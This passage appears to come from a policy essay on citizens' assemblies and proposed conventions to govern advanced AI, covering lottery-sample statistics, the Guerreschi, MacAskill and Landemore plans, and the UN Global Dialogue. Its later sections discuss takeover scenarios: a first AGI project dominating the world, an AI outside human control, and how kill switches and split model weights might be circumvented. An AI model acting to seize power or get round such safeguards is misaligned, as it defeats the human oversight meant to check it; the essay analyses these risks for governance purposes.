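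Official reaction has been slight. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers promoted the calls at London Climate Action Week in June 2026. The closest to an official response seems to be a video, listed in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Insights and news from the Global Citizens' Assembly*, in which the COP30 strategy chief, Túlio Andrade, recommends citizens' assemblies as a model for climate action. He supports the method, but this is not an answer to the 22 calls. *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* (Gustin, 2026) reports that the next summit, COP31 in Turkey, opened with a day on food, farming and health but ended in November with little action on food systems. Eight months is too short for a fair test, but so far there is no sign that governments have adopted the assembly's proposals.

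### What a sample of 105 can show

If organisers could draw 105 people at random from the whole world, a country with 1 per cent of humanity would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.99^105) of having no member. Smaller countries would usually have none.

| Share of humanity | Country of about this size | Chance of no member |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | United States | 1% |
| 2% | Bangladesh | 12% |
| 1% | Germany | 35% |
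| 0.5% | Canada | 59% |
| 0.1% | Laos | 90% |

Large countries would be sure of some seats, but the number would vary from draw to draw. India, with 17.8 per cent of the world's population, would get about 19 seats on average, and between 11 and 26 in 95 draws out of 100.

Votes would also be an imprecise measure of wider support. If half the members supported a proposal, the 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 105), or 9.6 percentage points, so true support could plausibly be 41 or 59 per cent. Among the 20 or so members under 25, the margin would be about 22 points, which makes comparisons between age groups almost worthless.

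Stratified selection improves on this by dividing the population into groups and giving each a fixed number of seats, so that India's total and the balance between men and women no longer depend on chance. Stratification cannot give every country a member, because the UN has 193 member states and the assembly had 105 seats, but it can guarantee each region its share.

Stratification also reduces the margin of error when the groups disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of one half of the world's population supports a proposal but only 30 per cent of the other half does. In a simple random sample, some of the error comes from drawing too many people from one half. Fixing the number of seats for each half removes that part of the error, and the margin falls from 9.6 points to 8.8. If the halves were split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, it would fall to 5.7. If they did not differ, stratification would not change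 the margin.

The 2026 rules, which capped large countries and gave extra weight to vulnerable ones, also made the membership more varied but less representative of the world's population. Anyone using the assembly's votes to estimate world opinion would first have to reweight them.

None of these calculations allows for bias in who agrees to take part. If half of humanity supports a policy, and supporters are one and a half times as likely as opponents to accept a host's invitation, supporters would make up 60 per cent of the assembly. That error of 10 percentage points is as large as the margin of error in a simple random sample, and enlarging the assembly would not reduce it. The organisers of the 2021 assembly tried to guard against such bias by asking candidates whether climate change was a global crisis. About a third of members had answered no, in line with a world survey, yet the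 evaluators noticed no climate denial in the discussions. Many members told the evaluators that they had known too little to give a meaningful answer.

Enlarging the assembly to 1,000 members would reduce the margin of random error to about three percentage points, but the organisers would need around 1,000 hosts and many more interpreters. They also argue that a small group has better conversations. A hundred people may well be enough to find arguments and compromises that governments have missed, but they are too few to measure world opinion precisely.

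### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has convened much larger groups, called Community Forums, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to design and run. In December 2022 more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality, including how far companies should police members-only spaces. In October 2023 about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide AI chatbots.

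The forums used deliberative polling, in which participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject online in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Researchers compare the participants' answers with those of a control group that did not take part. Without such a group, the 29-point shift of 2026 is harder to interpret. The process takes hours instead of weeks, so organizers can afford to include many people. But if 6,000 participants were spread evenly over 32 countries, each country would have fewer than 200, with a margin of error of about seven points.

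Participants in the 2023 forum broadly accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that users knew about it. This was useful guidance for product design, and Meta could act on it without asking anyone else, whereas the organisers of the Global Assembly could not change climate policy on their own.

Meta also chose the subject and the countries, and could decide what to do with the results. It asked people how it should manage virtual spaces and chatbots, not whether it should build them or who should control the company. Participants could therefore influence Meta's policies but gained no power over the company. Holding the forums was probably better than deciding everything internally, and publishing the results made them slightly more awkward to ignore. But the forums were only consultations, and Meta could stop holding them if it disliked the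 results.

### Who can speak for humanity?

The organisers of the 2021 assembly promoted it as "a snapshot of the human family". Wilson, in DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), calls the 2026 assembly permanent and representative of the world's population, and says that discussions on AI will follow. Their case rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. In his foreword to the 2021 evaluation, the political theorist John Dryzek argues that a global assembly should be compared with the other ways citizens can take part in world politics, not with an ideal. UN consultations have been haphazard, and organisations from rich countries dominate global civil society. People like the Nepali farmer and the Indonesian fisherman who sat in the 2026 assembly would seldom be heard through either.

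This is a good argument for listening to such an assembly, but it does not show that anyone has authorised it. Sieyès's extraordinary representatives had a mandate because the nation appointed them, whereas nobody appointed the members of a lottery assembly, and hardly anyone outside knew that it was meeting. With 105 seats, there is one member for every 78 million people, compared with one for every million in the Chicago draft. The Global Assembly's guide, which is worded more carefully than its publicity, says that members "represented only themselves" while together approximating a sample of humanity.

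Supporters can reply that members chosen by lottery show what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject and discuss it. That may be more useful than a poll of uninformed opinion, but it creates a problem if the public later has to approve the result. If the 29-point rise refers to the same proposal that 85 per cent or more of members approved, support must have started between 56 and 71 per cent. Referendum voters would not have attended the sessions, so their support would probably be closer to the starting figure, even before any campaign against the proposal. Chile's first convention had a similar problem, since its members were much keener on radical change than the people who voted on their text.

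A more practical objection concerns who sets the agenda. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), a British study, concludes that experts and organisers help to shape the recommendations whatever method is used, so these never simply reflect what citizens already want. In 2021 the Global Assembly's expert committee concentrated on cutting emissions and on what could be done within five years. The assembly's members said little about adapting to climate change, although this matters greatly in poor countries, and did not discuss whether economic growth should end. Curato and colleagues suggest that the committee's choices may partly explain these omissions. They recommend giving citizens a say in setting the agenda, but do not work out how to do this on a global scale.

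The people who controlled the agenda were also much less varied than the members. Six of the ten in the Central Circle were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, where well over half of humanity lives. Most of the facilitators and notetakers came from outside Europe and North America, but the evaluators concluded that the power to raise money and choose the subject lay mainly in rich countries.

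Funding reinforces this, because foundations can decide whether an assembly meets and what it discusses. A group that wanted a global assembly on migration or the debts of poor countries would have to find a donor who thought the subject important. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* lists six funders, including the European Climate Foundation, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation, the Swedish body that also backs the campaign to review the UN Charter. No evidence suggests that any funder told members what to conclude, and the advisers on content included an employee of the agricultural company Bayer and a former supermarket director as well as campaigners.

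Unlike global assemblies, national assemblies have a government that asked for their advice. President Macron commissioned France's climate convention, and several of its 149 proposals became law. *Where next for global climate deliberation* argues for giving global assemblies a formal role in climate negotiations, partly to counter vested interests. Curato and colleagues suggest that an assembly could focus on a single item under negotiation, or gain recognition as a constituency in the UN climate process, as business groups, farmers and trade unions have. Either would give members a clearer audience, though governments would still make the decisions.

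Democracy International and Democracy Without Borders have a more ambitious plan, summarised in the newsletter The Orbital. They want the UN General Assembly to set up a permanent framework that UN agencies could use to call citizens' assemblies when needed. The General Assembly would do this under Article 22 of the Charter, which allows it to create subsidiary bodies without the consent of the Security Council's permanent members. This would avoid the main obstacle to Charter reform. It would also provide an official convener and more stable funding. But the General Assembly cannot give a subsidiary body powers it lacks, and on war, weapons and climate it can only make recommendations to governments.

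## Proposals for a founding convention or world assembly on AI, 2023–2026

Since 2023 several writers have proposed assemblies to settle who should control advanced AI and on what terms. Some want governments to found new organisations by charter or treaty. Others would ask ordinary people what they want from AI and rely on public pressure to make companies and states pay attention. The proposals also differ in whether they could begin without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

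### Guerreschi's constituent assembly

The idea goes back to March 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the best way of settling rules for AI to the US Constitutional Convention. Rufo Guerreschi, who organises conferences on AI and digital security in Geneva and campaigns on these issues, turned the remark into a plan. *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (Guerreschi, 2023) describes Altman as having called for a global constituent assembly. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the…* (Guerreschi and Savio, 2024) more modestly describes him as having called the Convention a "platonic ideal", which does not commit him to holding one. Altman does not propose a convener, a way of choosing delegates or a rule for ratification in either account.

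Guerreschi wanted a few neutral campaign groups and willing states to act as conveners. By the end of 2024, enough countries from different parts of the world would agree on rules for electing the assembly, which would meet in Geneva for two months in 2025. He suggested that it found three organisations:

- a Global AI Lab, which would develop leading AI under human control and share the returns with member states and their citizens
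- a safety organisation, which would enforce a worldwide ban on hazardous AI
- a security organisation, which would certify trustworthy computer systems for controlling AI and for confidential diplomacy

The timetable soon slipped. The first conference, due in March 2024, had moved to June by the time of the second essay.

That essay, written with the journalist Roberto Savio, explains how a small group of countries could start the process. In 1786 delegates from five American states met at Annapolis, Maryland, and called for the convention that wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia the following year. Guerreschi and Savio think as few as seven countries could do the same for AI and attract dozens more before the assembly met. Its charter would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it, which would mean five states out of seven. The US Constitution had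 a similar threshold of nine states out of thirteen. The essay leaves open whether the charter would also bind participants that refused to ratify it.

The plan doesn't depend on the United States or China, though both could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more voting power than other members. The 2023 version would have admitted either country only if both agreed to take part. That rule would have prevented the assembly from becoming one side's project, but it would also have let either country keep the other out by staying away.

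Annapolis is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because the five states there included Virginia, Pennsylvania and New York, which were among the most powerful in the confederation. Seven small or medium-sized countries would be starting without either superpower. Guerreschi and Savio answer that members would still gain bargaining strength in trade and safety negotiations, and that the organisation would remain open to everyone. The International Criminal Court, which Guerreschi also cites, supports the claim that smaller states can found an institution this way, but it has very limited power over the large states that refused to join.

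Guerreschi and Savio also overstate what happened in 1946 when they write that the American and Soviet plans both proposed an atomic agency free of the great powers' veto. Only the American plan, presented by Baruch, proposed this, so the two superpowers never both offered to submit to a common authority.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill would have the United States convene the meeting. His concern is a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself, by as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to deal with a long list of new problems. His plan has four steps:

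1. A panel of leading experts decides when the explosion has begun. Technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators guide the panel, but it makes the final judgment.
2. The United States, which has committed itself in advance, pauses its most advanced AI development for one month.
3. During that month it holds a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts, such as stealing the trained models of American companies.
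4. The convention drafts a series of treaties.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious danger of taking control and before one country becomes far stronger than the rest. Other states could then still apply pressure, for example by withholding essential equipment or through nuclear deterrence. But he wants it late enough for politicians to see that something extraordinary is close and for delegates to use AI to help them deliberate. A fixed threshold would turn a gradual process into an event that politicians and campaigners could prepare for.

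The agenda would extend well beyond AI regulation to who may use newly valuable resources in the oceans and space, how to control new weapons, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and what rights digital beings should have. MacAskill would handle these issues together because they affect one another and would all become urgent at about the same time.

Foreign delegates would advise, but the United States would probably make the final decisions, which makes the convention closer to a treaty conference with a dominant host than to a constituent assembly. He has considered giving other countries more power but thinks this would make the plan much harder to sell in Washington. His precedent is the founding of the United Nations, whose Charter he describes as almost wholly American. That understates the Soviet and British roles. If the United States had a large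 lead in AI, it would also need other countries' cooperation less than Roosevelt needed Stalin's.

MacAskill raises several objections himself, the most obvious being that a country in the lead has little reason to stop. He replies that a pause could reduce the risk of theft, interrupted supplies or a pre-emptive attack. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an upheaval in which they might lose their own positions. And a country more than a month ahead would still be in the lead after a month's pause. He admits that this last point also limits the plan, since a country only a few months ahead might think even a short pause gives up too much of its lead.

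Another objection is that the United States could soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill thinks it might honor them anyway, or that the negotiators could build in guarantees, for instance by moving further AI development into an international project. He also concedes that the plan suits only an intelligence explosion of medium speed, since a convention would be too slow if AI advanced over days, and ordinary politics could cope if it advanced over decades.

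He thinks the best alternative to planning a convention is to write substantive rules now. He replies that waiting would give delegates better evidence and better AI assistance, and that scheduling a convention would encourage people to prepare drafts beforehand. That is reasonable, but the scheduled convention requires a commitment that the United States is not offering. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in September 2026 the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown.

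A month is also very short. The Philadelphia delegates, who spoke one language and had a much narrower agenda, took nearly four months. The San Francisco conference took two, although the great powers had already written most of the text. Another four months passed before the Charter came into force. If the pause ended on schedule, development would resume while legislatures were still considering the treaties. MacAskill hopes the convention could be extended if necessary, but the state losing its lead would have to agree.

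He describes the plan as a work in progress and says he does not currently intend to pursue this line of research. It has nevertheless drawn attention to the useful question of when an assembly should meet, which other proposals tend to leave vague.

### Landemore's global AI constitution

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, begins with the people whom expert discussions leave out. In June 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern…*, made the case for governing AI through citizens chosen by lottery. Landemore would still prefer a worldwide series of meetings in person, ending in a global citizens' assembly. By August 2026 she thought there might not be time. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, therefore proposes three tiers, which run at different speeds:

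1. **Consultation by chatbot.** AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into an interim constitution within months, with separate results for each region.
2. **Online deliberation.** People would discuss that draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
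3. **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The companies come first because they already have the users. Landemore cites a billion monthly users for ChatGPT, the same for Meta AI and more than 900 million for Google's Gemini. She also cites smaller trials, including one in 2023 in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. In another, in 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude in 159 countries within a week. For the second tier, she cites Meta's Community Forums. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s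 Too Late*, adds Engaged California, a state government platform that is already hosting an AI-assisted public deliberation on how AI affects work and society.

Even a billion users are only about 12 per cent of humanity. The three services together would reach about 35 per cent if nobody used more than one. Guerreschi and Savio count more than three billion people who are offline or cannot read, so the people left out would not be a random sample. The American companies have also not offered these chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese firms would have to run the consultation there, and the American or Chinese government might distrust the results collected by the other country's firms.

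Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This argument holds only if there is time to correct the draft. If AI develops as quickly as she fears, the only text may be the interim one, produced by the companies whose conduct it is supposed to guide.

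Their models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 leading models with those of people surveyed in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. She suggests that several models could debate the draft, leaving a record of their disagreements, but the same few companies would still control them. It would probably be a better check to publish anonymised answers so that outsiders could produce rival summaries.

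Company sponsorship raises a similar problem for the organisers. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* questions whether an exercise commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can amount to real oversight. It concludes that company experiments are useful building blocks but should not be the final system. Landemore broadly agrees, so she wants public authorities to run the third tier and the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process.

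The finished constitution would bind states only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who violated it would damage their reputations. The Declaration gained influence without legal force, but slowly. The General Assembly adopted it in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it came into force only in 1976. A constitution for AI that took 28 years to acquire legal force would do little about a danger expected within ten years.

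Landemore adds some quicker penalties. States that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips or computing power, and diplomatic credibility. These losses might persuade a country that has to import its chips, but they are much less threatening to the United States, whose companies design the most advanced ones. Some body would also have to decide to exclude a state and enforce that decision, and a declaration of principles does not create one.

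| | Guerreschi and Savio | MacAskill | Landemore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | A few states | United States | AI companies, later the UN |
| Members | Delegates chosen under rules the states agree | United States and states that pause | Chatbot users, online participants and citizens' assemblies |
| Product | A founding charter | Several treaties | A statement of principles |
| Approval | 65 per cent of participating states | Ordinary treaty ratification | Global assembly, with referendums where possible |
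| Enforcement | New safety organisation | Left to the negotiators | Reputation and loss of benefits |

The plan with the widest participation has the weakest means of enforcement. Another would be convened by a state strong enough to enforce the results, but it gives other countries only an advisory role. The assembly of smaller states would have a real charter but few resources. Landemore puts Europe's share of the world's computing power at 5 per cent, so even a group that included all of Europe would struggle to build a leading AI laboratory.

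Democracy Without Borders reported in 2024 that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had also suggested adding an assembly of citizens from around the world to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one. The assembly could have given the company binding instructions without a treaty or any involvement by states, but OpenAI would first have had to change its own rules to allow this.

### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

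On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to his company's systems. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), co-written by Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, argues that this was not enough. It describes two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and says that American companies and officials use the second to resist binding rules on the first, arguing that China would win if America slowed down.

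Landemore and Tang think the AI races between companies and between countries are closer to a stag hunt, a situation taken from Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people describe these races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and will settle for the hare only if they expect someone else to leave. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that one company or country could gain by racing.

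Trust becomes harder as the group grows, even though everybody wants the same thing. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter left waiting gets nothing. Staying is worthwhile if the chance that all the others will stay is above 50 per cent. With one rival, that rival needs to be just over 50 per cent likely to stay. With five rivals who decide independently, each needs to be about 87 per cent likely to stay, and with ten, about 93 per cent.

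Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties in the AI race need assurance more than coercion, so a slowdown would require verification and an observer all sides trust, not a world authority with power over everyone. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a beginning. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk limits they apply, so competitors have limited reason to trust the results, and rival governments have even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of the leading companies and national governments.

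The argument depends on what each government expects from racing. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 6 to each side and winning the race alone is worth 10, unless AI causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent expects 5 from racing alone and would rather slow down with the other side. One that puts it at 10 per cent expects 9 and would rather race. If it also fears falling behind, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Verification would not help with such a government, because proof that its rival had slowed down would not make racing less attractive.

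President Trump seems to see it that way. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The American public appears more cautious. In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll asked a different question. Better evidence of the dangers might therefore convince governments that the race is not worth winning, and so do as much as better monitoring to make a slowdown possible.

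Tang wants to slow only some AI development. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), from two days before the essay, Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang says that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep accelerating, and that they should get the computing power meant for poorly understood systems. This would reduce the cost of restraint for companies. But somebody would have to decide which systems belong in which group, and the same general-purpose model can both translate a letter and attack a computer network.

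People chosen by lottery could not test a model for dangerous abilities themselves and would have to rely on experts. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a division of labour that might help. Officials need to act quickly in an emergency, so an assembly could set the limits of their authority beforehand and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Similarly, citizens could decide how much risk is acceptable, and inspectors could report whether a model exceeded it.

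An assembly would still struggle to be credible to every side. To be independent of companies and governments, it would need other funding, and foundations have their own priorities. It would also need members from China, whom organisers could hardly recruit and protect unless the Chinese government at least tolerated it. American officials might then doubt that those members were free to speak, and Chinese officials might doubt an assembly that depended on American donors.

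### The UN Global Dialogue and the Citizens' Track

The UN already has a forum on AI open to every member state, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, and the General Assembly settled its terms by consensus in August 2025. The forum has no power to make rules, and its task, as Digital Watch explains in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, is to help governments and others discuss AI governance.

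The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired it with El Salvador's Egriselda López, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online. Unlike the delegates at San Francisco, however, those in Geneva had no mandate to produce a charter, and they had only two days for discussion.

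The result was an 18-page summary by the two chairs, published in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise but also wide-ranging risks.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

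Hardly any government would object to these statements, none of which deals with licensing training runs, inspecting models or halting development. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) attributes this difficulty to the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy, which is that every country can take part on formally equal terms. Anything they all accept therefore tends towards the lowest common denominator. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) is more positive and describes a rare opening while other opportunities for international cooperation are shrinking rapidly.

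The second session will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, and the discussion will draw on the next report of an independent scientific panel. The Center on International Cooperation expects the new chairs to work towards common understandings on priority subjects. That would go further than a summary but still fall well short of a negotiated treaty. The Dialogue could still help anyone planning a convention, because it brings almost all the likely participants together every year and shows where they disagree.

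Campaigners want to include ordinary people in these meetings. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) presented five possible designs, including regional panels that would send delegates to AI summits and an independent global assembly chosen by lottery. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that grew out of discussions held alongside the AI summit in India. The coalition's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Iswe Foundation, which convened the 2026 assembly on food and climate.

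*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) sets out the coalition's programme. Communities would hold their own assemblies on AI, and a global deliberation would connect them with international negotiations. The central proposal is "docking points", places in the official process where governments agree to hear and consider citizens' conclusions. These would address a known weakness of the 2021 climate assembly, whose organisers had no agreed route to the negotiators at Glasgow.

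The coalition is still preparing. Davies (2026), in *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, describes a July workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on linking citizens to the Dialogue and to an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In September the Citizens' Track on AI held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A link to the Dialogue would give citizens a better hearing, but the Dialogue could only discuss their advice. A link to the summit may be more useful, since governments and companies can make specific promises there, although nobody can force them to follow through.

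### The case for working locally

No public authority at world level has the power to enforce an assembly's conclusions. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, and the governance researcher Stefaan Verhulst therefore recommend starting with cities and regions. According to DemocracyNext's summary of their article, global bodies produce broad, non-binding principles, while cities and regions are already developing practical rules. Local governments know the circumstances, people tend to trust institutions close to them, and officials can test a policy and change it quickly. Local governments can also hold citizens' assemblies that advise someone with the power to act. The article counts more than 150 examples of this "AI localism" around the world.

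The argument works well for decisions about how to use AI. A city can choose whether its police use facial recognition or its schools buy a particular chatbot, but it cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in another country, and its own rules will not protect it if that model escapes human control. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues for a global assembly because national rivalry drives the race, which local assemblies can do little about.

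National governments offer a middle course. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected American citizens that would choose a small set of constitutions, or principles that AI models must follow. Only companies whose models adhered to one of these constitutions could win federal contracts. The US government could enforce this through its purchasing rules without a treaty, but people elsewhere would have no say, and a company that did not need government business could ignore the council.

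Some local governments also have unusual influence over AI because of where companies are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so its legislature can regulate companies whose models people use all over the world. An assembly of Californians could in principle have more effect on those companies than a global assembly without a government's support, but the Californians would be deciding for about eight billion people who cannot vote in the state.

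## Whether those who control AI could bind themselves to a convention

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the right to make a decision under rules that other people accept, while effective control is the ability to carry out a decision or block it. In July 1789 Louis XVI had the right to command his troops but could not count on them to obey. A founding convention on AI might similarly be entitled to make decisions but have nobody to carry them out.

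Suppose a holder, meaning whoever controls the most capable AI systems or enforces a halt on their development, calls a convention. It promises the convention authority over licensing, inspection, the halt and the decision to resume development. The day after the signing, the holder's engineers would still have the passwords, its guards would still stand outside the data centres, and its armed forces would still enforce the halt.

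The holder could also shape the text without giving orders. As convener, it would choose the date, the guest list and the first briefing papers. It would protect the delegates and probably supply much of their information. The delegates would know that it could overrule them. Suppose they thought the holder had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a draft that ended its power to resume development, and a 90 per cent chance of accepting one that left it a veto. They might well choose the second even if they thought it only a fifth as good.

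Elster found that assemblies usually become independent of their conveners, but in his clearest cases the convener was weak or losing control of its own soldiers. A holder of advanced AI might instead be growing stronger while the assembly met.

### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill's one-month convention would meet before any country had pulled far ahead. He has also considered what might happen if one project did pull ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, without anyone having founded one:

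1. The project has to decide what its AI will obey. The obvious choice is to give its governing board the last word, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing.
2. The AI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, far beyond human ability.
3. This gives the project enough of an advantage to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
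4. The project then determines what happens next. It could give power back to others, but only if it chose to.

The argument assumes that the builders can make the AI do what they intend, since otherwise the AI, not the board, would be in control. It also assumes that progress is fast and continues for a long time, and that the project can manage without outsiders. The faster the progress, the greater the advantage a given lead provides. If AI capability doubled every six months, a project six months ahead would be twice as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubled every two weeks, the same lead would mean 13 doublings, making the project about 8,000 times as capable.

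Domination is the most doubtful step. Building an army takes factories, and other countries have nuclear weapons and would see at least some of what was happening. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that rivals could obtain a copy of the AI by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They call an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but say only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. That possibility is enough to make the danger worth planning for.

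They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. This is probably true of a company that officials understand. But they also warn that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, and someone who could do that might also mislead a government.

Forethought's note concludes that if the first project may end up governing the world, it is better for several governments to run it than for one government or a company. MacAskill and Hadshar would restrict control to democracies and make the arrangement explicitly temporary. They argue that extending representation from one ruler to a hundred million people is a much larger gain than extending it from a hundred million to eight billion. This is a sensible way to think about the danger of dictatorship, but it makes the exclusion of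 most of humanity seem minor. The nine founding members that MacAskill suggests elsewhere have about 9 per cent of the world's population.

### When it pays to break a promise

A temporary arrangement depends on whoever controls AI keeping a promise to give up that control later. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that people in power have trouble making such promises believable because no outside agency is strong enough to enforce them. Ordinary contracts work because courts and police can enforce them against either party, but nobody would be able to enforce this promise.

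A simple inequality shows when the holder would be tempted to take its power back. Retaking power pays when

p·G − (1 − p)·L > C

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is what the holder gains if it succeeds, L is what the holder loses if it fails, and C is the value of complying with the agreement. With the purely illustrative values G = 100, L = 50 and C = 40, the condition becomes 150p > 90, so the holder does better by breaking the agreement than by complying when p is above 0.6.

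In general the threshold is (C + L) / (G + L). Changing one number at a time gives the following results:

| Change | Breaking the agreement pays above |
|---|---|
| None (G = 100, L = 50, C = 40) | p = 0.60 |
| Complying is worth more (C = 70) | p = 0.80 |
| Failure costs more (L = 150) | p = 0.76 |
| The prize is ten times larger (G = 1,000) | p = 0.09 |

The last row is the most worrying for AI, because superintelligence would greatly increase what a holder could gain by breaking its promise and would probably increase its chance of success too. A promise that was credible when the holder signed it might no longer be credible a year later, even if its wording stayed the same.

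The most concrete ideas for lowering p come from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also by MacAskill. His nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. He therefore adds physical safeguards against an American takeover:

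- **Kill switches.** The leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres.
- **Split weights.** Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight.
- **Dispersed data centres.** Half would be outside the United States.

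Suppose a holder without these safeguards would succeed four times out of five. If the safeguards stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, p would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.6. Stopping a little over a quarter would be enough to make an attempt unprofitable. But if the prize were ten times larger, the safeguards would have to stop about nine in ten.

Such safeguards may not be enough to bind those who control AI. Whoever occupies a building can look for the kill switch and disconnect it. The weights have to be decrypted to run, so someone with access to the machines has a chance to copy them. The United States would still have half of the project's computing power if it lost every foreign data centre. As a complement, the 2025 proposal *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would have a special division prepare response plans for, among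 other things, a power grab from inside the project. These plans matter because a takeover needs people to carry it out, at least until machines can replace them.

### Promising before anyone has won

A holder whose p is already above the threshold has no selfish reason to accept safeguards that lower it, but two rivals who do not yet know which of them will win may have one. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose each has an even chance of becoming the holder, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 50. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 to each side, so a shared convention worth 40 is better for both. A country that put its own chance of winning above 60 per cent would still prefer to race. The best time to bind the future holder is therefore before anyone is a clear favourite.

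The same reasoning applies inside a country. A president who must leave office in a few years may want limits on AI because a rival could inherit control of it.

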